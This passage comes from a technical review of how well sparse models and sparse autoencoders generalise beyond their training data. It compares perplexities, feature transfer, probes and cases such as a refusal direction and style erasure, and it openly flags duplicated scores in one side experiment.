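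Comparing models of different sizes helps separate a general loss of ability from poor transfer. The largest sparse model and the 24-layer ordinary model of width 1,024 have almost the same perplexity on text like their training data, 11.63 and 11.76. The sparse model is better on LAMBADA (31.91 against 49.29) but worse on WikiText (21.98 against 15.99), and it scores 32.6% on ARC-Easy, against 56.3% for the ordinary model. Two models can therefore perform about equally on the kind of text they were trained on and differ greatly elsewhere, which is a serious weakness in compute multipliers that come from matching loss on a single kind of text.

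Loosening the restriction gives the most direct evidence that the restriction removes something the model would use to predict the new text. In the 8-layer model of width 1,024, raising the number of active units from 64 to 512 lowered perplexity on training-type text by only 2%, from 16.13 to 15.81. On WikiText, perplexity fell by two-thirds, from 71.23 to 24.19, close to the ordinary model's 20.96. A designer who tested only on training-type text would see almost no reason to allow more units.

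Adding two dense layers likewise improved perplexity on text like the training data but worsened it on WikiText, from 44.93 to 71.23.

These side experiments contain some reporting errors. The models with 8 and 64 active units have identical scores on all six accuracy tests, and the model with 128 has the same scores as the ordinary model. The perplexities have no such duplicates, but someone should repeat the experiment before relying on their exact values. The WikiText results are also uneven, as the 24-layer sparse model of width 2,048 does worse than the 16-layer one. These problems can't easily explain all six WikiText gaps, though, because each is at least twice the gap on text like the training data.

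### Does an autoencoder still rebuild unfamiliar states?

A sparse autoencoder can fail on new data even when the language model it is applied to performs well, because the autoencoder has its own training set. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane et al., 2024) gives a clear example from Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model whose hidden states contain a direction linked to refusing requests. Autoencoders trained on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, could not rebuild that direction from a few understandable units. The unit most related to refusal was too broad, and steering the model with it worked less well than steering with the direction itself.

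To fix this, the researchers trained a new autoencoder on chat data. The language model was the same in both cases, so the information was already in it and the first autoencoder had failed to isolate it. Web text contains few examples of an assistant declining a request, so this is a real example of a feature that is rare in training data but important in use.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports a similar but broader effect. Autoencoders trained on text from one domain explained about 15–20% more of the variance in the hidden states of two Gemma 2 models than the general-purpose Gemma Scope autoencoders did, and they recovered more of the loss. The improvement held across different dictionary sizes and numbers of active units. The performance losses from splicing in the previous section are therefore specific to the text used to measure them, and a general-purpose autoencoder may do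 noticeably worse on specialised material.

Comparing the dictionaries themselves is less informative, because their features also depend on the autoencoders' random starting weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared autoencoders that differed only in those weights and found that, with 131,000 units on a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B, they shared only 30% of their features. If an autoencoder trained on chat and one trained on web text have mostly different features, the difference in data might explain only part of the mismatch.

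Performance also depends on the underlying network. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) tested autoencoders for several image networks on images unlike the training set. The autoencoder for DINOv2, a general-purpose network, gave the best results, while the one for a ResNet trained only on ImageNet did worse than the baseline. The researchers suspect that the ResNet's own hidden states don't generalise well, in which case no autoencoder could fully repair them.

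### Does a unit keep its meaning?

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a unit's label still fits on new data. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* using *answerability*, which is whether a question can be answered from the information given. They compared autoencoder units in Gemma 2 with *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the hidden states.

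In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, the best units reached an accuracy of about 0.8 and the probes about 0.9 on data like the examples used to choose the units and train the probes. Results on other datasets varied widely. Several units did well on questions about equations, and a few matched the probe on another dataset, but many that had done well on familiar data did not transfer. Sometimes the dictionary contained a unit that would have transferred, but the usual method of picking the best performer on familiar data did not select it. This is a problem when only familiar examples are available, because several units can perform equally well on them but differently on new data.

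*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that a unit may rarely fire wrongly on unfamiliar inputs simply because it rarely fires on them at all, so it can be mistaken for a reliable one. It may also recognise a new concept but cover only part of it. A dog unit that stayed off for every unfamiliar animal would never fire wrongly on them, but it would miss any dog that looked unusual.

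*SAeUron* (2025) trained an autoencoder on 25 artistic styles, then used its units to stop an image generator from producing a chosen style. This worked 99.76% of the time for styles in the autoencoder's training set and 51.00% of the time for styles outside it. The paper presents the second figure as evidence that autoencoders generalise effectively. Some transfer did occur, since no unit had been trained on those styles, but a method that fails about half the time would be a poor safeguard against unwanted output.

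Better training can narrow the difference. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) hid part of the input while training an autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, which made classifiers built on its units work considerably better on unfamiliar data. More masking also reduced feature absorption but made reconstruction less accurate. Choosing an autoencoder by its reconstruction error or splice cost could therefore mean picking one whose units transfer less well. Even with masking, probes trained on the raw hidden states did better, so the hidden states contained usable information about the new data that the autoencoder's units did not make available.
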